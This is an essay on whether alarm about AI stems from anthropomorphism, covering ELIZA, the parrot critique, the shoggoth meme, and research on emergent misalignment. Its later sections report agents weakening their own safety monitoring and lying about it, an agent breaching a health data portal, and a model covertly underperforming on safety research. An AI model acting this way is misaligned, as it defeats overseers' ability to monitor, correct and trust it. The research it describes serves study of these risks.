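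In 2021, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues expressed this idea by calling language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string words together by probability without reference to meaning. After the pause letter cited their paper, the four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds". They wrote that such language deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind the text, and that people then trust the program too much and blame it for harms for which the companies that built it are responsible.

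In *Stop Treating AI Models Like People*, Sasha Luccioni and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the mistake "overattribution". They pointed out that a chatbot may claim to understand language one minute and deny it the next, which suggests that it has no stable belief on the subject. As evidence for the third premise, they cited a tweet in which Hinton compared the second stage of a chatbot's training to "parenting for a supernaturally precocious child".

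Yet Marcus signed the pause letter. He was worried about unreliable programs that people trusted, and in their article he and Luccioni warned of fraud, bad medical advice and unhealthy emotional attachments. So someone can accept the first three premises and still be alarmed, although Marcus and Hinton were alarmed about different things.

Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper) publicly told Senator Murphy that his description of ChatGPT was wrong. She worried about people trusting programs too much and seeing agency where there was none. In June 2023, she and LeCun argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research threatens human existence. LeCun's criticism was mainly about goals. He said people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human nature onto machines, and that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate. According to PC Gamer's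 *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, his signature on the pause letter was fake.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a version of this criticism that doesn't require anyone to sense a mind in the machine. In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), he argued that people mistake performance for competence. When we see a person do one thing well, we can usually guess what else they can do, but the same guess fails badly with a program. In his example, someone told ChatGPT that a table didn't fit in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT said the table, then agreed that a smaller car might help, a mistake nobody who wrote as well would make.

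Language makes the mistake especially tempting. *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes Brooks as saying that people see a program use words well and conclude that it can do any office job, since those jobs require skill with words.

Brooks had also seen many earlier waves of excitement. He listed about 25 techniques, from the search programs of the 1960s to image generators, that had each persuaded people that human-level AI was close. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 25 disappointments in a row, gives the chance that the next technique will also disappoint as

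$$\frac{25+1}{25+2} \approx 0.96$$

This is a good reason to begin as a sceptic, but as with the residents near Vesuvius, the formula leaves out anything people can learn by examining the thing itself. Brooks saw this difficulty and quoted Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that people first overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it. He asked whether he was now undervaluing one himself.

### Whether GPT-4 was like ELIZA

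Weizenbaum wrote that the magic of a program "crumbles away" once someone explains how it works. This is true of ELIZA, because anyone can trace each reply back to a template. GPT-4's critics offered a similar explanation when they said that it only predicts the next word. But that describes the task OpenAI trained the model to do, not how the model does it. If the next word in a document is the answer to a sum, one way to predict it is to do the sum. In 2023, nobody could trace GPT-4's answers the way anyone could trace ELIZA's replies. Critics therefore couldn't prove that GPT-4 lacked understanding by describing its training, nor could its admirers prove that it understood.

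ELIZA and PaLM also differed in where the content of their replies came from. ELIZA built "What makes you think I hate you" entirely from the user's words and a stock phrase. PaLM's explanation of Hinton's joke was not in what Hinton had typed. A user could read depth into ELIZA's vague remarks, but a generous reading would not have made a wrong explanation of the joke correct.

Hofstadter rejected the idea that chatbots' words mean nothing. In his 2023 podcast interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he recalled a program he had written in the 1960s that made grammatical sentences out of randomly chosen words. Those words meant nothing, because nothing connected them to the world. He came to think that symbols gain meaning when they keep track of real things consistently over a long time, and he thought chatbots' words now did so "a great deal". He also mentioned a failure, in which ChatGPT claimed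 to prove that every number of the form $3n+1$ is odd. (If $n$ is 1, the number is 4.)

On this view, Bender's octopus falls short because it has heard too little, and it might do better if it had overheard people discussing bears, sticks and weapons for years. Bender could reply that the octopus would still know about bears only at second hand, which is true, but most people know about Antarctica that way too.

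Weizenbaum himself argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines. To judge how dangerous a program is, we need to know whether it understands computer networks well enough to break into one, and we can test that without settling what understanding is.

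The critics had a stronger case about goals. GPT-4 produced text only in response to messages. Luccioni and Marcus noted that it had no inner agent and no long-term memory, and nothing in an ordinary chat suggested lasting aims. But Bostrom and Russell had written about more capable machines that people would give goals to, and their arguments did not depend on those machines having feelings.

LeCun's objection can be answered similarly, because Hinton's argument about subgoals depends only on control being useful for almost any task, not on machines enjoying power. LeCun may still be right that engineers can design machines that don't seek control. If so, Hinton has made a mistake about engineering rather than attributed a mind to a machine that lacks one.

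### Whether the illusion caused the alarm

People overrate machine text, as the experiments on long explanations showed, but the critics lack evidence that this caused the fear of catastrophe. In the one survey that measured both worry and how much of a mind people attributed to language models, those who attributed more tended to be less worried.

Evidence that experts fell for the illusion is also thin. Hinton's remark about parenting was a figure of speech, and a single tweet isn't enough to show that he meant it literally. Bengio had searched for ChatGPT's failures before it impressed him. Both could still have been influenced by the illusion, but a critic who says it changed their minds has to account for the reasons they gave, such as progress on reasoning and the ability of copies of a model to share what they learn.

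By 2025 Hofstadter had received dozens of emails from people who believed they had found signs of consciousness in a chatbot, a better example of clever people falling for the illusion. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Marcus published a reply in which Hofstadter warned of "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans". Hofstadter thought his correspondents had forgotten how many stories about conscious robots the models had absorbed. Their mistake, if it was one, was like Lemoine's and concerned whether a chatbot has feelings.

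Hofstadter is the most interesting case because he was an authority on the illusion and was also frightened of the technology. In July 2023, soon after the podcast came out, he wrote an essay for The Atlantic about a text a reader had sent him, in which GPT-4 explained in his voice why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In fact, he had written a dialogue with an unusual structure and called it "FUGUE" on a whim. It wasn't a fugue, but the word gave him the idea of writing dialogues in real musical forms, which is how Bach got into the book.

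In the extracts in *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), Hofstadter says GPT-4's version had "zero authenticity". The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reports his worry that the program's confident tone would convince even highly intelligent people that machines could replace human authors, a belief he called an illusion. In the same essay, he described such models as "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakes.

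Hofstadter saw through a sample of GPT-4's prose and was still afraid, which shows that recognising the ELIZA effect doesn't necessarily remove the fear. Two of his reasons, the flood of fakes and the speed of progress, don't depend on the machine having a mind. The illusion may still have contributed to his fear, because he had just told Kim that GPT-4 felt to him like something that deserved the word "I".

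People can also make the opposite mistake and deny a machine abilities that it has. If, as Brooks argues, good performance on one task is a poor guide to a program's other abilities, then so is bad performance. A person who thought a smaller car would help with the table would probably fail a bar exam, but GPT-4 scored near the top on one despite making plenty of silly mistakes elsewhere. The mistakes that critics collected were good evidence that the programs were unreliable, but much weaker evidence for Brooks's claim that "GPT-n cannot reason".

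The timing is also a problem for the conclusion. Bostrom published in 2014 and Russell in 2019, before any chatbot could hold a decent conversation, and Hofstadter told Google's engineers that he was terrified eight years before ChatGPT. An illusion that began with the chatbots can't have produced those arguments, though it could have won them new supporters. Debunking arguments bear on whether that would count against the supporters' estimates. According to these arguments, a belief loses its justification if its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

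### The charge that the alarm distracted from present harms

Gebru and colleagues also charged that talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from harm that AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. This charge has little to do with ELIZA. Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and colleagues did agree with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media.

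Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the charge in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. According to a review, netwars' *The AI Con* (2025), they see "doomers", who predict disaster, and "boosters", who promise wonders, as alike because both talk about an all-powerful machine and neglect what is happening now. Eye magazine quotes their complaint that people who say they care about humanity's future should campaign to cut carbon emissions, while the industry builds models that use more and more energy.

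Someone could accept the charge that alarm about catastrophe distracts from present harms and still think that catastrophe is likely. To test the charge, researchers would have to find out whether present harms received less coverage, funding and legislation as the alarm grew, or whether interest in one kind of harm increased interest in the other.

A cynical version of the criticism is that the alarm is advertising. Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the story of an apocalyptic superintelligence is a "massive marketing scheme" for seizing resources and power. That might explain why the heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement, since calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful. It doesn't explain Bengio's alarm well, because he was a university professor who came to doubt the value of his own life's work.

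### Capability since 2023

The critics and those they criticised disagreed partly about what language models would become. AI's recent results in mathematics are especially useful for judging that disagreement, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how well it reads.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically, so elegant prose could not affect the result. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis posted on the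 forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

Test scores rose just as quickly. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best program scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

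None of this shows that GPT-4 could reason well in March 2023. It was a much weaker model, and the critics were right that people should not rely on it. But Brooks had written about "GPT-n", and predicted that such models would never produce original work themselves, however large they became, though "some other sort of engine" attached to them might. He could say that the systems of 2026 have such an engine, because they have had a great deal of extra training and many work in teams with tools. Even so, in January 2023 he had told people to calm down because very powerful AI was not around the corner. Bengio and Hinton, who expected rapid progress, had the better forecast.

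Brooks's distinction between performance and competence has held up better than his forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that runs FrontierMath, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Someone who judged them only by their FrontierMath scores would have expected much better work.

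Mathematicians also still check the models' output. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes using models to find references, write code and attempt proofs. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find the mistake, then reads it critically himself. He finds them useful but says they need "considerable supervision".

The critics have changed their positions by different amounts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks repeated that a language model gives something that "sounds like an answer", which is different from an accurate answer, but he also acknowledged real progress in coding assistants. His more recent essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed at which a technology spreads, and that reshaping the world economy takes decades.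 That could be true even if the models became excellent tomorrow. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus forecast that nobody would build artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as people in all areas, in 2026 or 2027. Epoch's findings are consistent with that so far.

Bender has changed her position least. She tells people to call ChatGPT a "conversation simulator", and GeekWire quotes her view that "artificial intelligence" is itself an anthropomorphising term. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. This is a fair complaint about the word and a good reason to ask which system someone means, but it has no bearing on what a particular system can do. Her account of meaning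 also faces a harder test now than in 2020, because it has to explain how a program that learned mostly from text can prove previously unproved theorems.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the parrot comparison itself "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it in 2026.

### Agents that misbehave

AI companies use "agent" to mean a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In 2023 people had to build such programs, such as AutoGPT, around GPT-4. Companies now sell agents, and evidence about machine agency increasingly comes from records of what agents did.

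By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, one of these agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

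Two other cases are closer to what Bostrom and Russell described. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were trying too hard to finish their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

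Over-persistence would be reassuring to someone who feared that the agents hated people. It is less reassuring to anyone who has read Russell, because he warned about machines that pursue the task they were given and remove whatever gets in the way. Whether or not the agent wanted anything, the monitoring was weaker afterwards, and nobody had asked for that.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) offers a different kind of evidence. The company gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable and about 10% when it was safety research, and it did not report doing worse. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. A user impressed by fluent prose would not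 have noticed the underperformance, and OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed it too.

These reports support the claim that AI systems can act against their makers' intentions in ways that matter. They don't show how often this happens, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and 19 cases don't give a rate without the number of tasks its agents carried out. None of the cases described here involved an agent that seized power or kept up a long plan to do so. LeCun can still say that no machine has shown a wish to dominate, but agents that weaken their own monitoring make it harder to dismiss the fear of losing control as a projection of human nature.

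Gebru drew a different lesson in 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with a Chinese news site, where she warned against letting companies use an out-of-control model as an excuse to escape responsibility. This repeats her point from 2023 that builders are accountable for what they build. It is compatible with the fear of losing control, because a company can be responsible for a model it cannot control. Bender and Hanna remain dismissive. The notes for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of their podcast, refer to "AI safety" grifters.

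### Felt experience

We can't infer from the proofs or the misbehaving agents whether a model feels anything, because a machine without feelings could do all of it. On this question, the critics' argument is as strong as it was in 2023.

Hofstadter has even moved towards them. He told Kim in 2023 that if a chatbot's words have meaning, it has ideas, and if it has ideas, it is thinking and is conscious to some degree. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the programs were. In his 2025 letter he wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, such as suffering, joy and the fear of death, and that he found nothing like genuine thinking in the passages his correspondent had sent. But those passages were excited chatbot prose about consciousness, and the same models might have impressed him more on a hard problem.

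When Anthropic began to study the welfare of its models, Marcus accepted in *New adventures in AI hype* that it was reasonable to ask what would count as consciousness in a machine and how to measure it. But he suspected that the company's real purpose was to advertise how clever its product was.

The writer Ted Chiang argued in The Atlantic in June 2026 that AI is not conscious. According to a chatbot-written summary in Harnad's *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, Chiang's main point is that skilful conversation is not evidence of feeling. Most of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 would probably have agreed that the systems of that time were not conscious.

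## The image of a language model as a monster with a smiling mask

In late December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest posted a crude black-and-white drawing of two nearly identical monsters with tentacles and many eyes. One was labelled "GPT-3", and the other, which held up a small smiley face, was labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Over the next few months, the drawing became a popular way of saying that a chatbot's friendliness hides something stranger.

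### From Lovecraft to The New York Times

The monsters are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's horror story *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936). In the story, an ancient civilisation creates these shapeless creatures as slaves. They can change form to suit a task, and in time they develop minds of their own and rebel.

*Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, by Goujon and Ricci, traces the comparison with AI to 2015, when a Reddit user asked whether a many-eyed animal produced by a Google image program was a shoggoth. That user was commenting on how a picture looked, whereas TetraspaceWest was describing GPT-3 itself. According to Know Your Meme's page of the same name, TetraspaceWest's drawing was a reply to someone who had written that "Humans can't accept the truth about GPT-3" and that they had therefore modified it. TetraspaceWest called the creature an "incomprehensible-eldritch-horror". "Eldritch"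 is Lovecraft's word for ancient beings that people cannot understand, so the description is mainly about incomprehensibility and doesn't imply that GPT-3 intends any harm.

Elon Musk posted a version of the image in February 2023, which got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In March, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used another version to explain how companies train chatbots, and her posts got nearly 700,000 views. Kevin Roose wrote about the image in The New York Times on 30 May, the same day as the one-sentence statement on extinction. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) recount in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that a friend in the industry had congratulated Roose on "glimpsing the shoggoth" after his conversation with Bing. Roose thought the image captured the anxieties of people who work in technology.

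A monster is easier to picture than a falling loss curve, so the availability heuristic predicts that people who had seen the drawing would find an AI catastrophe easier to imagine. Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts that linked shoggoths with AI, but counting posts can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. If the drawing did alarm people, they didn't need to talk to a chatbot for that to happen.

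### The two stages of training

The drawing sums up how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_n)$$

The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Engineers call the first stage of training pre-training and the resulting model a base model.

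Predicting text well can take a lot of knowledge. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this.

A base model can continue a text in many voices and has no fixed manner. In *Janus Simulators*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2023, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a user who asked GPT a question and got a poor answer. When the user asked how a very smart AI would answer the same question, the answer was much better. The model was continuing a text both times, and a clever answer was a more likely continuation of the second text.

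The second stage, post-training, makes one manner the default. It includes the example dialogues and human feedback that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In a labelled version of the drawing from February 2023, the one Toner used, the monster's body stands for pre-training, a small human face for the example dialogues, and the smiley, captioned "cherry on top", for human feedback. The caption refers to Yann LeCun's comparison of machine learning to a cake, in which most of the information a machine learns from is the cake and reinforcement learning is only the cherry. The comparison is about how much information each kind of learning provides, and a small amount of training can still have a large effect on behaviour.

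### Trained, alien and hostile

People have taken at least three claims from the drawing: that the model's friendly manner is a surface produced by training, that what lies beneath is unlike a human mind, and that what lies beneath is hostile.

The friendly manner certainly comes from training. Raters rewarded politeness, and Alexander wrote that if they had rewarded the model for saying it was Darth Vader, it would have said that instead. But calling the manner a "surface" is misleading, because post-training alters the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, whereas a mask leaves the face behind it unchanged.

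Marks and colleagues found signs of this deeper change when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin flip. The user promised to set a harmless probability problem if the coin came up heads and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variations on this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The trained model was writing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected more than its own lines. In other cases post-training seems to change little. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might.

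People disagree about whether the underlying model is unlike a human mind. Chatbots make some mistakes that people of similar ability would not, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with requests they would normally refuse. But base models learn from human writing, and the post that TetraspaceWest replied to had called GPT-3 "a mirror". Alexander argued that people are also prediction engines shaped by reward and punishment, though such a broad comparison leaves out a great deal. Marks and colleagues report more specific evidence that models represent the assistant using many of the same internal patterns they use for human characters in stories. They warn that these patterns may also be the easiest for researchers to interpret, which would make models look more human than they are.

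Hostility doesn't follow from either of the other claims. A hurricane, for example, is nothing like a human mind, but it has no wish to hurt anyone. The suggestion of hostility comes from Lovecraft's plot, in which the enslaved monsters rebel. A powerful AI could be dangerous without being hostile, but the argument for that depends on premises about goals and control, like Russell's, which the drawing doesn't contain.

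Alexander thought the smiling mask might be more dangerous than the monster. A pure text predictor seemed to him to have no aims, but a model trained to play a helpful agent might try to take over the world to help people more effectively.

### Two uses of the same picture

Critics who compare GPT-4 with ELIZA can use the smiling mask to warn that a chatbot's apologies and good manners are poor evidence that it understands or cares about the user, because they come from training. People who fear AI can point to the tentacles and say that something is behind the manners. A reader who imagines a monster inside the machine instead of a kind person is still attributing a mind to it.

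*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that the image dehumanises models but still compares them with people, although a model "cannot be cold-hearted, just as atoms cannot be hot". *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) groups the shoggoth with "helper" and "student" as metaphors that imply a humanlike, sentient being. The researchers reached this classification through discussion and did not test how readers understand the image.

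A language model can be described as a monster without supposing that it has a mind. Farrell and Shalizi argue that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. These are also vast and inhuman, and they can do a lot of damage without a hidden mind.

### A simulator of many characters

In September 2022, before the monster was drawn, a writer who uses the name Janus published *Simulators*, which offers a different picture of a language model. It compares GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both a person and a rock but don't have the person's goals. Similarly, GPT can produce a hero and a villain in the same scene without having the goals of either, and it will end the scene if that is the likelier continuation. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

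Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* as a remedy for anthropomorphism. They illustrate it with the game of 20 questions. A person normally picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot has not picked one unless it has written it down. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works the same way. Many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and each new message rules some of them out.

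The simulator picture explains Sydney's declaration of love to Roose without assuming a monster behind the mask. Fiction is full of rejected lovers and rogue AIs, and Roose's questions about a shadow self made such a character a likely continuation. On this view, there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model, so Roose saw another mask, although his friend thought Roose had glimpsed what was behind it.

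Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* describes an online argument about this from March 2023. One writer asked whether a model might consist only of masks, with nothing beneath them. The essayist Gwern replied that masks don't compute, so something beneath them must be doing the acting. That is true, but whatever does the acting may have no aims of its own, just as a film projector doesn't share the aims of the characters on the screen.

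In the view of a language model as a simulator, there is no schemer hidden behind the mask, but this isn't entirely reassuring. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a program can send email.

### Narrow training and changes of character

The strongest test of these pictures was discovered by accident. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw the user had not asked for. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans, or that a user tired of her husband should consider hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions,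 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human interests, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of 48 questions the figure was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The newer GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time.

This supports one part of the drawing, because fairly little training undid the polite manner. But it doesn't suggest that the manner had been hiding hostility. Betley and colleagues also tested models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, which should have exposed a hostile creature if one was there. Those models complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly malicious. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a class. The effect seems to depend on what the training answers imply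 about the character giving them.

Marks and colleagues explain this with what they call the persona selection model, in which training examples act as evidence about who the assistant is. Bayes' rule shows roughly how this could work. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that the assistant is malicious. A malicious assistant would slip a flaw into a given piece of code 60% of the time and a well-meaning one 2% of the time. All these figures are invented. After one flawed answer, the chance that the assistant is malicious becomes

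$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.01}{0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.23$$

and after two it is about 0.90. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would probably supply it, so the chance stays near 1%.

The calculation can't be the whole explanation. It implies that 6,000 flawed answers would make malice practically certain, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions normally. Some of the probability may have gone to other characters, such as a careless programmer. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence is too weak to treat all further training as Bayesian updating.

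Other researchers have looked for these characters inside the models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models and found that the harmful training strengthened internal features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers could also make misaligned models behave almost normally again. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the relevant patterns exist before the harmful training, and that blocking them during it prevents the broad change.

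When its polite manner failed, the model therefore behaved like a familiar villain from human writing, and nothing like Lovecraft's incomprehensible creature. This fits the simulator picture better than the shoggoth one.

Some results fit the image of a masked monster less neatly. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved badly but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. The second group may have been playing villains who lie, or they may have had no consistent character. Either way, a user could not find out that such a model was harmful by asking it about itself.

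According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned models further training on harmless material. The models then passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original harmful training. This is the finding closest to the drawing, since a friendly manner did hide harmful behavior, though only because the researchers had trained that behavior into the models.

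None of this rules out a shoggoth in future systems. Programs that learned Go by reinforcement learning, without human games to copy, became superhuman at pursuing a goal, so a model can act purposefully without a humanlike character. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking and the model learns to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it. Marks and colleagues did not notice their persona model becoming a worse guide to behaviour when companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but they think it could become much less useful as post-training grows.

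## Whether a psychological cause discredits a risk estimate

Even if vivid conversations with GPT-4, or the sense that it had a mind, did frighten people in 2023, AI may still be dangerous. People often arrive at true beliefs for odd reasons. But someone who discovers that a feeling produced her estimate of a risk has some reason to reconsider it, though it isn't obvious how far she should lower it, if at all.

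Philosophers use debunking arguments to examine such cases. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* points out that psychologists use "debunking" more broadly, for any way of getting people to drop an unfounded belief, such as the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism. A doctor who shows a parent the vaccine trials is debunking in the psychologists' sense, while one who says, "You only believe that because of a frightening television programme", is debunking in the philosophers' sense.

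### The argument in premises

For the alarm about AI, the argument would be:

1. A vivid conversation with a chatbot caused the belief that AI is likely to bring about a catastrophe.
2. The conversation would have caused this belief whether the risk was high or low.
3. A belief lacks support if its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true.
4. The belief therefore lacks support.

According to Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), a debunking argument has two premises. The first is that a belief has a certain cause, and the second is that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't track the truth. A simple example is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Philosophers disagree about whether such a cause undermines a belief when the person doesn't know about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*,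 some think a fact can defeat a person's justification even if she is unaware of it, while others think only her own experiences and beliefs can. But Kahane thinks that, on any plausible theory, someone who learns that her belief came from a coin flip should give it up.

A common objection to discrediting a belief by its psychological cause is that this commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Kahane's example is the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who wants to reject the ideas has to find fault with the reasons Marx gave. Bengio and Hinton also gave reasons for their views on AI risk, and a psychological diagnosis of either man would not change how good those reasons are.

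Kahane still thinks that origins can matter, but only if the first premise is that the off-track cause left no room for anything that would have led the person towards the truth. A weaker premise isn't enough, because every belief has irrelevant causes somewhere in its history. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. Marx's disease might merely have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Or it might have given him the belief and led him to look for reasons, and the good reasons he found might then have sustained it.

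Bengio may have become afraid first and found good reasons afterwards, through his reading in the spring of 2023. But fear can also affect the search for reasons, leading a frightened person to accept weak arguments. Bengio's own account can't rule this out, though people who were never frightened can read the same arguments and judge them.

Debunking a belief by explaining its psychological cause weakens it most when the person has few other reasons for it. Kahane makes this point about moral intuitions, and it also applies to stated probabilities. Hinton can defend his claim that copies of a network can share what they learn, but his stated probability of extinction is a gut estimate. An explanation of what caused that estimate would therefore weaken it much more than it would weaken his argument about copying.

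### Rebutting and undercutting

A debunking argument can't show that a belief is false. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think that a conclusion is false, from an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. A debunking argument is an undercutting defeater. For example, if something looks red, we normally have a reason to believe that it is red. Someone who then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, and that red light can make things of other colours look red, loses this reason. But she shouldn't conclude that the thing is some other colour, because red things look red under a red lamp too.

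Proof that engineers can reliably control very capable machines would rebut the belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The discovery that any fluent machine alarms people would only undercut that belief, and only for people who held it because they were alarmed. The ELIZA criticism is an undercutting argument, so even if it were entirely correct, its supporters would need separate reasons to think the risk is low.

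The philosopher Matthew McGrath notes that defeat can also be partial, so that a reason still gives some support but less than before. If an object looks red in a sunny room, learning that a dim red lamp is shining on it should make someone slightly less sure of its colour. The experiments on vividness suggest that its effect is fairly weak, so learning that it influenced a risk estimate should only slightly reduce confidence in the estimate.

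The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. This memory both causes and justifies his belief. Similarly, Hinton came to believe that a program could explain a joke because PaLM had explained one. Pointing out that someone believes something only because they talked to a chatbot is therefore not a criticism until we know what the chatbot did.

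### When learning a cause should lower confidence

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

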